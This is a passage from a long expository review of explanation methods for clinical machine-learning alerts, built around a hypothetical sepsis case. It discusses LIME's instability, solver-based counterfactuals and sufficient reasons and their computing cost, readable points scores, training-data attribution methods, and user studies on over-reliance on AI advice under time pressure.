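variations. For example, if 1,000 variations give 0.84 and the test requires 1.645, it needs about 3,800. When two features matter equally, no number of variations can separate them, so S-LIME also needs an upper limit. More variations take more time, too. According to *BayLIME* (2020), running the original model accounts for most of LIME's computing time, and reducing the number of runs makes the explanations less consistent.

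Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, found that how much LIME's explanations change between runs depends heavily on the model. They ran LIME ten times on one patient for each model, using 5,000 variations of the patient's data per run, and measured the Jaccard distance between the resulting lists of features. This is the share of features on either list that aren't on both, so two lists of five that share three features are 57 per cent apart. On breast-cancer data, the average distance was 9 per cent for a random forest and 58 per cent for a small neural network. On liver and hepatitis data, it was 16 to 18 per cent for random forests and 39 to 55 per cent for neural networks.

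Zafar and Khan's own method replaces the random variations with real training records similar to the patient. Its distance was always zero because it removes the randomness. Fixing the random seed in ordinary LIME would also give a distance of zero, but this would hide the variation without improving the explanation. The new method also depends directly on which records are in the archive.

Taking more samples doesn't remove LIME's dependence on its reference, the values that replace removed features. *GLIME* (2023) compared explanations computed with different references. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average Jaccard similarity for the most important feature stayed below 0.7. The similarity between two single features is either 0 or 1, so the top feature differed in more than 30 per cent of comparisons.

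### Searching for the smallest change that flips a prediction

Morales and colleagues look for a counterfactual, a changed version of the query that gets a different prediction. Their data describe breast masses by 30 numeric features, such as the size of cell nuclei and the depth of dents in their outlines. They trained a random forest of ten trees, each at most ten levels deep, on half of the cases and tested it on the rest.

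Their program translates the forest into a logical formula and gives it to a satisfiability solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The solver first searches a small neighbourhood around the query for a point with a different prediction. If it proves there is none, the program widens the neighbourhood by 1 per cent and tries again.

For the model that jumps at a lactate of 2.5, suppose the search starts with values within 0.05 of the woman's 2.6. After 69 widenings, it has covered every value within 0.0993 and found no flip. The next widening extends the range to 0.1003 and includes 2.5, where the prediction drops to 40 per cent. The smallest change in lactate that flips the prediction is therefore known to within 1 per cent. This precision requires at least one unsuccessful search. If the starting neighbourhood contains a flip, the program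 stops immediately, and a much smaller change might also have flipped the prediction.

The unsuccessful searches are the most useful to a doctor worried about measurement error. Running the model once confirms that 2.5 gives a different prediction, but only a proof rules out every smaller change. If the laboratory's analyser is accurate to within 0.05, a measurement error can't have caused the alert. If it is accurate only to within 0.2, the doctor has a reason to repeat the test or order a more precise one. Morales and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use the margin to pick the cheapest sensor that is accurate enough.

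The margin is harder to interpret when more than one feature changes. In one of the paper's examples, the solver's counterfactual changes seven features at once. A bar chart shows the percentage change for each, but these percentages aren't separate safety margins. Suppose a model raises an alert if lactate is above 2.5 or pulse is above 110, and a patient has 2.6 and 112. Both values must fall slightly to cancel the alert. A short bar for lactate would suggest that a slight laboratory error could cancel the alert, but no error in lactate alone could do so.

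The forest misclassified 17 test cases. Morales and colleagues report that correcting these errors would require raising "worst concavity", a measure of the deepest dents in the tumour's cells, by 5 to 10 per cent. This might help a developer find a badly placed threshold, but it can't help a doctor, who doesn't know which predictions are wrong and can't change the shape of the cells.

### Whether the argument for proofs holds

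Morales and colleagues argue that explanations for critical decisions should not depend on properties of data. They consider explanations from LIME and SHAP brittle because these methods depend on such properties, whereas proofs about the trained model do not. They conclude that proofs are the best basis for split-second decisions, which also assumes that people can obtain and use the proofs that fast.

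An explanation can legitimately depend on data. A doctor can reasonably ask why one patient's risk is higher than that of other patients on the ward, and any answer has to use data about those patients. Dependence on data becomes a fault when it is accidental, as when the explanation changes with the random seed, or when the screen doesn't show which patients are being compared.

The paper's evidence for brittleness is weak. It defines brittleness only for models, as a failure to generalize beyond narrow assumptions, and gives no measure for explanations. Its plots show how often each feature was among the n most important across all test cases, but explanations of single predictions are supposed to differ between patients. If lactate were the top feature for 60 of 100 patients and pulse for the other 40, the plot would put lactate first in 60 per cent of cases even if LIME gave each patient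 the same explanation on every run.

Morales and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which explanations changed greatly between similar inputs, but the model's behaviour may have changed too. Kiourti and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to an image, keeping the altered copies numerically close to the original. The network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of up to 0.05, and 85 per cent with noise of up to 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare explanations only between inputs that get similar outputs. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can reach similar outputs in different ways.

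The 100 runs by Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem, since neither the model nor the input changed. They are much better support for the claim that LIME can be brittle, at least with 1,000 variations. The runs did not include SHAP, and for forests, some algorithms calculate SHAP values exactly, without random sampling.

A proof about a model holds only while the model stays fixed. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, give the example of a bank that tells a rejected customer what to improve, then updates its model before the customer has done so, and the old advice may no longer work. Their method retrains the model many times, for instance with different seeds or slightly different data, and counts how often the counterfactual still gets the desired prediction. If it does in all 20 of 20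 retrained models, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it would in at least 91 per cent of such models. If it fails in one of the 20, that minimum falls to 82 per cent.

A proof about one trained model doesn't show whether other training runs would produce the same decision. In the earlier example, where only one training run in twenty would have raised an alert for the woman, a solver could still prove that small measurement errors don't affect the deployed model's alert. The proof would be correct even though the alert depended on the random seed.

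Data can also affect a counterfactual when the model is fixed. Finding the smallest change requires a common scale for features such as lactate and temperature. Morales and colleagues standardized each feature by its spread in the dataset. If the solver measures neighbourhoods in those units, the same absolute change would count as smaller in a more varied group of patients, and a different counterfactual might become the nearest. The hospital could avoid this by scaling each feature by the known error of the instrument that measures it, which would also be more useful to the doctor.

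The nearest flipping point may not describe any possible patient. Morales and colleagues present their solver's ability to find counterfactuals where there are no supporting data as a strength. This can help with unusual patients, but the solver might also propose a cell nucleus with a larger radius and a smaller area. They acknowledge that their program doesn't treat features such as age as fixed. LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness, because changing features independently can also produce impossible patients. A proof that no flip exists nearby avoids this problem because it covers both possible and impossible patients.

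The paper reports no solver times and no trial with people, so it doesn't show whether the logical method would work for split-second use. It is also inconsistent about LIME and SHAP, calling the logical method complementary to them but elsewhere concluding that nobody should use them for safety-critical applications. The case for using the logical method alongside them is better supported, because the two approaches provide different information. LIME and SHAP rated the average number of dents per nucleus as highly important, and the solver found that small changes in it often contributed to flipping a prediction. Worst concavity was also important, but flipping a prediction usually took a larger change in it.

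The experiment doesn't test training-data attribution. Retraining experiments provide the evidence that lists of former patients can be unstable, and running a solver on a trained forest can neither confirm nor replace that evidence.

### Sufficient reasons

Instead of finding a change that flips the prediction, a solver can find a set of feature values that guarantees it. Such a set is called a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define a set S of features as sufficient for a query q if

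f(x) = f(q) for every x with x_S = q_S and ‖x − q‖ ≤ ε,

where f gives the predicted class. The features in S keep the query's values, and the rest may vary within a distance ε. In an older version of the definition, the rest may take any value at all.

The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for sets from which no feature can be removed. Suppose a model raises an alert if lactate is high, or if pulse and temperature are both high. For a patient with all three, high lactate is sufficient, and so are high pulse and high temperature together. Both sets are minimal, because removing any feature from either one means the alert is no longer guaranteed. Only the lactate set is minimum, meaning no sufficient set is smaller. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) also distinguish minimal from minimum sets in *FAME*.

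The standard algorithm starts with all the features fixed and tries to release them, or let them vary, one at a time. For each feature, a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checks whether the prediction could change if that feature and all the released ones varied. If it couldn't, the feature is released too. In the alert model, releasing lactate first leaves pulse and temperature as the reason, while releasing pulse first leaves lactate. Both explanations are proven, but which one the doctor sees depends on an arbitrary order. The algorithm also can't test the features separately and release all those that pass, because lactate and pulse can each vary alone without cancelling the alert, but varying both can cancel it.

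A verifier can often prove sufficiency by calculating the range of possible scores for each class. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs. The query (0, 1, 1) gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the first input varies between 0 and 1 while the other two stay fixed, the score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always scores higher, and the second and third inputs are sufficient for the prediction.

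For larger networks, calculating the exact ranges of the scores takes too long, so verifiers often use ranges that are certain to contain the true scores but may be too wide. If these wider ranges don't overlap, the proof is valid. If they overlap, the verifier can't determine whether the prediction could change, and the explanation may keep features it doesn't need.

### The cost of a proof

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The standard algorithm needs one such check per feature. To save time, recent programs reuse earlier results or test features in batches.

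De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested networks of very different sizes in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The table gives the average time per handwritten-digit image on one graphics processor. An activation is a unit that applies a non-linear function, and the number of activations largely determines how hard a network is to verify.

| Network | Activations | Standard explanation | Explanation that separates unknown features |
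|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 21 seconds | – |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 48 seconds | – |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | About 25,000 | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | About 230,000 | 4 hours | 74 minutes |

The times are only roughly comparable, because the allowed changes were larger for the bigger networks and the last row averages three images. Both convolutional networks had also been trained to be robust to small changes. For colour photographs, a standard explanation of the largest network took over seven hours. That network has about 17 million parameters, while Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for a language model with 3,000 times as many. Influence scores are estimates without such a guarantee, so the comparison shows how much computation the guarantee requires.

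The last column of the table refers to a new kind of explanation. When a verifier runs out of time on a feature, the standard algorithm keeps that feature in the explanation. In an example with nine features of breast tumours, the standard explanation contains three, but the verifier found a flip for only one and ran out of time on the other two. De Palma and colleagues instead list features that time out as unknown and let them vary in later checks. For the largest network, an average of 207 pixels had known flips and 249 were unknown. Together these make up more than half of the image's 784 pixels, which is a lot for a person to read.

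Bassan and colleagues reduce the time by merging similar units into a smaller network whose ranges contain those of the original. Any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original, and the program restores merged units only where more precision is needed. They compared the results with Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient features by sampling. Each cell gives the share of explanations that were in fact sufficient and the average time.

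| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 seconds | 3%, 1.2 seconds | 17%, 0.1 seconds |
| SIS | 22%, 5 minutes | 0%, 9 minutes | 6%, 1.6 minutes |
| Proof, original network | 100%, 3.5 minutes | 100%, 31 minutes | 100%, 6.5 hours |
| Proof, merged network | 100%, 2 minutes | 100%, 20 minutes | 100%, 2.8 hours |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Anchors because one rare exception is enough to fail the test, while Anchors aims for features that preserve the prediction with high probability. Still, a user who took its explanations as guarantees would be wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

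Finding an explanation can be much faster if it doesn't have to be minimal. For one traffic-sign network, the program of Boumazouza and colleagues found sufficient sets averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an established program, took 185 seconds and found sets averaging 338. The faster program guarantees sufficiency but not minimality, and adding a final check for minimality raised its time to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a small residual network, a type of deep image network. They write that finding sufficient reasons is feasible for some simple types of model but computationally hard for random forests and neural networks.

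Most of these results come from images, which have far more inputs than a sepsis model. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, an earlier version of the same program, makes one check per feature, so 36 measurements need 36 checks, while a small image of a digit needs 784. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), VeriX failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 units per hidden layer, but it performed well on medical datasets. The paper's own method produces logical formulas of tens or hundreds of megabytes, which are too long for a doctor to read, while VeriX's explanations take up a few kilobytes.

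A hospital with a small network and a few dozen measurements could therefore use such proofs, provided it measures how long they take on its own model. For a large network that reads scans or clinical notes, the published results give little reason to expect a proof to finish while the patient waits.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for a third position in 2019, that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes settings and instead build models that people can read. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be equivalent to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where.

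Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations based on a second, approximate model are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a strong objection to LIME, which fits such a model. It doesn't apply to sufficient reasons, which leave out most of what a model does but are provably true of the prediction they explain.

A points score is an example of a readable model. Suppose a ward raises a sepsis alert at 6 points and gives 3 for raised lactate and 2 each for a fast pulse, a fever and recent bowel surgery. A patient with all four findings scores 9. Removing any one finding would leave at least 6 points, so a single mistaken finding would not change the alert, but any two would. Any three of the four findings are therefore a sufficient reason for the alert. A doctor can work this out without a solver, and each statement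 is exactly true of the model.

The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Zhou and colleagues write that such models are usually not powerful enough for modern tasks with many kinds of features and very large datasets. Rudin answers that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as in a sepsis record. Raw images and free text are harder for simple models because, for example, a single pixel has no meaning that a short rule could use.

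The hospital can settle the question for its own patients by testing both kinds of model on records that were not used to build either one. If a neural network finds 820 of 1,000 sepsis cases and a points score finds 815 with the same number of false alarms, there is little reason to choose the network. If the score finds only 700, choosing it would mean missing 120 more cases, which would be hard to justify by its readability alone.

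Simple types of model can also become unreadable. Zhou and colleagues mention decision trees with hundreds of leaves and linear models with many features. Even a short score still depends on its training data. If developers refit it on another year's records, lactate might be worth 2 points instead of 3, but the doctor could still see the change.

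## Whether explanations can be computed and used in time

A doctor can add up a points score in her head, but a list of former patients takes longer because a program must produce it and the doctor must then read it, decide whether to believe it, and act. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on training-data attribution has focused on the computing time. In 2024 they knew of no earlier work in the field that had asked users what they needed.

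### Work the hospital can finish before the alert

Only one factor in an influence score, the query's gradient, depends on the woman with suspected sepsis. The hospital can compute the rest when it trains the model and store one list of numbers for each former patient. When the alert goes off, the program only has to compute that gradient and multiply it by each of the 40,000 stored lists.

For a sepsis network with 10,000 parameters, the stored lists take up 1.6 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can do the multiplication in about a second or less. The hospital has to rebuild the lists whenever it retrains the model, but no patient has to wait for this.

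For a language model with a billion parameters that reads clinical notes, the same lists would take up 160 terabytes, so the program has to compress the gradients before storing them. One method, LoGra, shrinks both the rows and the columns of each layer's gradient. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its gradient is a table of a million numbers, and shrinking each side to 16 leaves 256. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes a newer method, LoRIF, which saves more space by storing low-rank factors of the small table. In the simplest case, the factors are one column and one row of 16 numbers each, or 32 in total.

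Compression makes the scores less accurate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested LoGra on a language model with half a billion parameters. LoGra's average linear datamodelling score over four datasets fell from 0.18 to 0.14 when the number of stored values per training text was reduced from 18,432 to 1,152.

LoGra took 5.6 hours to prepare 475,000 texts on one graphics processor. At that rate, preparing 40,000 patients' notes of similar length would take about half an hour. A hospital that retrains its model once a month could easily repeat the preparation each time.

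### Encoders that learn to imitate attribution

Computing gradients is slow because the program has to run the model forwards and backwards on every text. Sun and colleagues avoid this with AirRep, a small network that turns each text into 384 numbers. A training text's score is the product of its numbers and the query's.

AirRep is built on GTE-Small, an ordinary encoder for finding similar texts, and trained on the results of real retraining. To get those results, the researchers drew 10,000 subsets of 1,000 texts, fine-tuned the language model on each, and recorded its loss on held-out queries. AirRep then learned to tell which of two subsets had led to the lower loss. Pairs with nearly equal losses didn't count, because their order might have been due to chance.

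The table gives the linear datamodelling scores on four datasets of instructions and answers that AirRep was not trained on. TF-IDF is a standard way to match texts by the words they share.

| Method | Numbers stored per text | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | – | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GTE-Small, without further training | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
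| LoGra | 1,152 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

AirRep was about 80 times faster than the larger version of LoGra and at least as accurate on every dataset. All the scores are low, though randomness in the retraining probably accounts for some of that.

Plain similarity was almost useless on three datasets but equalled LoGra on SafeRLHF, whose answers are labelled safe or unsafe. Sun and colleagues also checked how often the top-ranked training text had the same safety label as the query. The labels matched for 91 per cent of queries with GTE-Small, 87 per cent with AirRep and 83 per cent with LoGra. Where the relevant property is visible in the text, a similarity search may be all a user needs, and it requires no training.

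Much of AirRep's lead over LoGra comes from how it scores groups of texts. Most methods add up the scores of the texts in a group, but AirRep gives more weight to texts strongly related to the query, so that hundreds of unrelated ones don't outweigh them. A version trained without this weighting averaged 0.20, only slightly above LoGra's 0.18. The weighting has no direct effect on a screen that scores three patients separately, although Sun and colleagues report that training with it also improves the encoder.

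Sun and colleagues used the same encoder to attribute the outputs of language models with up to seven billion parameters, and it did about as well as the best gradient methods. Sharing one encoder saves a lot of computation, but it also means that a query gets the same list whichever model produced the answer. If a hospital retrained its model with a new seed and kept the old encoder, the doctor would see the same list as before, just as with a similarity search.

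### What the time saved is worth

Influcoder, Kachler and colleagues' method, learns from influence scores rather than from the results of retraining. It is much quicker to set up, but it learns whatever errors the scores contain. Those scores compare only the directions of gradients and leave out curvature.

Kachler and colleagues tested it on two tasks with a one-billion-parameter language model. In the first, each method had to find 66 toxic conversations among 10,000. The measure is average precision, which is about 0.007 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. In the second, each method had to find, among 5,473 candidates, the training texts that stated a given fact. The table shows the share of those texts that appeared in the top 50.

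| Method | Toxic conversations: precision | Toxic conversations: time | Facts: share found | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 word matching | 0.29 | – | 35% | – |
| Encoder before training | 0.54 | 2 minutes | 28% | 8 seconds |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 2 minutes, plus 4 for setup | 46% | 7 seconds, plus 8 minutes for setup |
| Gradient similarity | 0.63 | 23 minutes | 49% | 15 minutes |
| LESS | 0.66 | 80 minutes | 50% | 43 minutes |
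| DataInf | 0.15 | 84 minutes | 47% | 107 minutes |

LESS compares gradients of a small set of added parameters, and DataInf also estimates curvature. Influcoder was only slightly less accurate than LESS on these tasks. Once trained, it took about as long as a similarity search with the untrained encoder, because both do the same computation.

It has a serious weakness for hospital use. Kachler and colleagues report that its performance drops significantly on data unlike its training data, and they recommend LESS or LoGra for applications that must handle arbitrary data. A hospital that began admitting a new group of patients would need to retrain the encoder, and the researchers haven't tested how quickly that could be done.

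In another of their tests, Influcoder ranked training texts more accurately than LoGra did when LoGra used a smaller stand-in for the target model. But they first averaged each text's influence over 800 queries, so an encoder could do well by recognizing texts that are influential in general, even if its rankings for individual queries were poor. Averages are suitable for choosing training data, but the doctor needs a ranking for one patient. The facts task is more relevant to her because it tests queries separately.

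The long times in the table are for scoring a whole collection. LESS took 80 minutes for 10,000 conversations, or about half a second each. If the hospital had stored those gradients beforehand, it would need to compute only one more for a new patient, and the doctor would wait about half a second plus the time for the multiplication. Influcoder would reduce that half second to about a hundredth of a second, which she wouldn't notice.

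Learned encoders are therefore useful mainly for very large collections. Sun and colleagues calculate that AirRep needs less total computing time than LoGra only after about 475,000 texts, because AirRep takes several hours to train. With 24 hours of computing, AirRep can process over 100 million texts and LoGra about 2 million. Influcoder needs less total time than LoGra after 25,000 texts, so it might save time on an archive of 40,000 records, but the hospital would process the archive overnight, when nobody is waiting for an explanation.

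### Similar images and skin cancer

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, tested whether similar cases help people diagnose skin conditions. Their 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Each participant diagnosed batches of 28 skin images, choosing between seven conditions, first without help and then with one kind of support.

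All the AI support came from the same neural network. One version gave a probability for each of the seven conditions, and another gave a single probability of malignancy. A third showed past images with known diagnoses, chosen because the network represented them much like the new image.

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. Neither the similar images nor the single probability improved accuracy. Participants took 16.5 seconds on average to answer with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities and 5.6 seconds without support. They also enlarged fewer of the similar images as the test went on, which Tschandl and colleagues take as a sign that participants had begun to ignore the images.

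Part of the explanation may be that the screen showed the four closest images for each condition, so every condition appeared equally often. Participants couldn't tell from the selection which diagnosis the network favoured, and had to compare the images themselves. Showing the closest images regardless of diagnosis, for example five melanomas among seven images, would have revealed much more of what the network had found. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that another form of image retrieval might still help.

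The sepsis screen also differs from this experiment because it shows former patients together with a predicted risk. The experiment compared similar images against probabilities and didn't measure what the images would add to the probabilities. It is good evidence that looking at cases takes time and that people may stop looking at them, but weaker evidence that cases are useless once the doctor has seen the model's prediction.

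### When the advice is wrong

An explanation should make people follow good advice and question bad advice. Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice by switching the network's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the correct probabilities but fell by 6.3 points with the switched ones, and even the experts did worse. This part of the study used only probabilities, so it doesn't show whether similar images would have protected anyone from the bad advice.

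*Position* (Dodge, 2022) cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that compared rule-based explanations, example-based explanations and no explanation. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade users to follow advice even when it was incorrect, and neither improved their performance. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this was because both gave details about a single decision without showing the reasoning behind it.

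In a larger study, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each participant judged 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map marking the important regions, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding the heat maps reduced it.

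Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. Participants were more likely to accept a wrong finding from the AI when its explanation contained a lot of correct information. The study didn't test explanations that use examples, but a list of former patients could plausibly have the same effect. Every detail of Patient A's record may be true even if the woman has no infection, and a doctor who recognizes a real and similar case may find a false alarm more convincing.

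### Deciding against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* measured how people use AI advice when they are in a hurry. In its second experiment, 316 members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on screen. Those under time pressure saw a 60-second clock for each alien but could take longer. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

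A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer 0.5. The last two columns give the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants accepted.

| Support | Score, no clock | Score, with clock | Seconds, no clock | Seconds, with clock | Poor advice accepted, no clock | Poor advice accepted, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice at the start | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
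| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure sharply lowered the scores of people without advice but only slightly lowered the scores of people with it. It also led those who saw the advice at the start to accept much more of the poor advice. Their scores still fell only slightly because good advice was more common than poor advice. Most alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model were false, so accepting alerts from a system like it just as readily would lead to many unnecessary treatments.

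Asking people for their own answer first reduced this effect but took 14 seconds longer under time pressure. A sepsis screen can't fully copy this, because the alert is the advice and often reaches a doctor who hadn't suspected sepsis. It could still show the woman's measurements first and prompt for a quick judgement before revealing the predicted risk and the former patients.

The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI isn't entirely consistent. In the first experiment, 159 people completed both timed and untimed sessions, and their reliance on poor advice wasn't significantly higher when they were timed. After a timed session, they kept working quickly in untimed ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people had less time to reconsider their first answer after seeing the AI's. Having less time usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps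 because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

In the puzzles, each recommendation came with an explanation, an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and participants could check it against the rules on the screen. The doctor on the ward cannot check a score of 0.6 for Patient A this way. She can read Patient A's record to see whether Patient A resembles the woman, but however long she studies it, she can't tell what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without that record.

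### What clinicians asked for

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, half of them still in specialist training. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm warning that a patient they hadn't been worried about would have a cardiac arrest within the next few minutes. The emergency clinicians imagined a system that ranked a patient as high-risk although the patient seemed generally well.

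When the interviewers suggested similar patients as an explanation, the clinicians didn't find the idea appealing for settings where time is short, but they thought it could be valuable when a model helps with diagnosis. They also doubted that anyone could define similarity well, because two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Some were interested in similar patients for another reason, to learn what treatment those patients had received and how it had turned out.

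A list built from influence scores isn't designed to answer that last question. Even if Patient A's record strongly affects the predicted risk, A's treatment may not be a good guide to the woman's. A search for patients who had a similar operation and measurements but different treatments would fit the question better, though a few cases couldn't show which treatment had worked.

The clinicians most wanted to know which of the patient's own measurements had led to the prediction, so that they could compare the basis for it with their own reasoning. They also asked for a measure of the model's certainty, and some suggested reporting only predictions with very high certainty. Many worried about alarm fatigue, in which staff see so many alerts that they stop responding to them. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should be short and point to something the clinician can do.

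The interviewers spoke to only ten clinicians, and chose ones who already knew about machine-learning tools. The clinicians were also describing imagined systems, and may be wrong about what would help them. Still, the interviews partly agree with the skin-cancer study, whose participants took longer over similar cases and then lost interest in them.

### The case against showing cases

Dodge argues that developers should generally not explain a decision by showing similar training examples unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it. He gives four reasons.

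People seem to dislike data-based explanations. In an experiment by Binns and colleagues, participants judged automated decisions, such as loan refusals, that came with different styles of explanation. The style that cited a similar case made decisions seem less appropriate and the process less fair, especially when participants could compare it with other styles. Dodge and colleagues found the same for predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Some participants thought the number of matching defendants was too small to justify the decision.

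This evidence is about whether people think a decision about someone else is fair, which isn't the question the doctor faces. People's preferences are also a poor guide to which explanations are useful. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's preferences between explanations didn't match how well the explanations helped them predict a model's behaviour.

Dodge's next objection is that the same distance between cases doesn't always mean the same thing. Two quite different patients may get the same prediction if they are far from the model's decision boundary, while a tiny difference near the boundary can reverse it. If the records omit something important, two patients who look close may not be alike. For example, if the archive doesn't record whether a patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system, the woman's nearest neighbour might be someone whose infection developed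 for a reason that doesn't apply to her.

The objection is strong against similarity search. Influence scores avoid part of it because they don't depend on a chosen distance measure, but they can't make up for missing information either.

Dodge also argues that similar cases are weak evidence for a strong claim and sometimes contradict it. For 16 per cent of the test cases in the reoffending study, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the outcome the model predicted. He counts this as a failure of the explanation, but such a contradiction could be the most useful information on a doctor's screen. If the model puts the woman's risk at 71 per cent but only 8 of 30 closely matching patients had sepsis, the doctor has a reason to examine her again before treating, and hiding those patients to make the explanation more consistent would make the decision worse.

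His remaining, practical reason is that the developer must still have the training data and be allowed to show them. Even a record without a name can contain enough details to identify someone, which is a concern on a surgical ward, where staff may remember a patient from last month.

Examples also have advantages. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes similar cases among twelve forms of explanation that people can understand without technical training. Tschandl and colleagues cite a pathology study in which letting doctors refine an image search themselves increased their trust in the search and its usefulness to them. That fits the clinicians' view that similar patients are more useful for working out a diagnosis than for responding to an alarm. A pathologist can investigate her own question by narrowing the search to the feature she is unsure about, whereas the sepsis screen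 gives the doctor three names she didn't ask for.

Dodge also cites Keane and Kenny, who surveyed 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user testing. Both the case against examples and any case for them therefore rest on a handful of experiments.

### Two minutes on the ward

Engineers can remove nearly all of the computer's delay. The program can start when a new laboratory result arrives, without waiting for the alert, and have the list ready before the doctor opens the screen.

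The hospital also has time to check whether the list changes with a new seed or a small measurement error. With ten models and 20 slight variations of the woman's measurements, these checks take 200 gradients, which a small network can compute almost instantly. A language model that needs half a second per gradient would take 100 seconds to compute them one after another, so the hospital would have to use several processors or make fewer checks.

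Some retraining experiments can also be prepared in advance. The hospital can't retrain without Patient A while the doctor waits, but it can train models beforehand that leave out whole groups, such as the patients with infections after bowel surgery, along with their comparison models. When the alert comes, the program only has to run the woman's measurements through them. The same models would be useful to developers, who in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues generally preferred attribution to groups of training data over attribution to single examples.

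The time the doctor needs is harder to reduce. Participants in the skin-cancer study needed about 16 seconds for a screen of small pictures, and reading a patient's record takes longer than looking at a picture. If the doctor spends 30 seconds on each of the three former patients, she has 30 seconds left for the woman. Better design can shorten the reading, for instance by replacing the three records with a one-line summary of similar patients, but she still has to judge whether those patients are comparable and then decide what to do.

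The value of this time depends on how often the list changes a decision for the better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list changes 6 decisions in every 100 alerts, improving 4 and making 2 worse. At 90 seconds per list, the doctors spend two and a half hours reading for a net gain of two decisions, or 75 minutes for each. If the list mostly makes false alarms more convincing, they spend the same time and do harm.

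The hospital could find out by showing the list for a random half of its alerts and comparing the treatment decisions with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Until then, the doctor would probably do better to spend her two minutes examining the woman's abdomen and ordering a second lactate test, since either could show her whether the alert is right and the three names cannot.

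## Explanation during the decision and explanation afterwards

Suppose the woman turns out not to have had sepsis. The next morning, an engineer opens the same alert to find out why the model put her risk at 71 per cent, and sees the same three former patients. The engineer can read their full records, correct or delete some of them, retrain the model and compare the results. If the list is misleading, the hospital loses some working time, but no patient receives the wrong treatment because of it.

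The doctor has no time to test an explanation, so she needs one she can act on immediately. The engineer has time to test, whether before the hospital starts using the model or after an error, and only needs suggestions worth testing. If three in ten lists point to a real fault in the training data, the other seven would mislead a doctor who relied on them. But an engineer who follows up five lists has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one real fault, provided the lists are independent and the tests are reliable.

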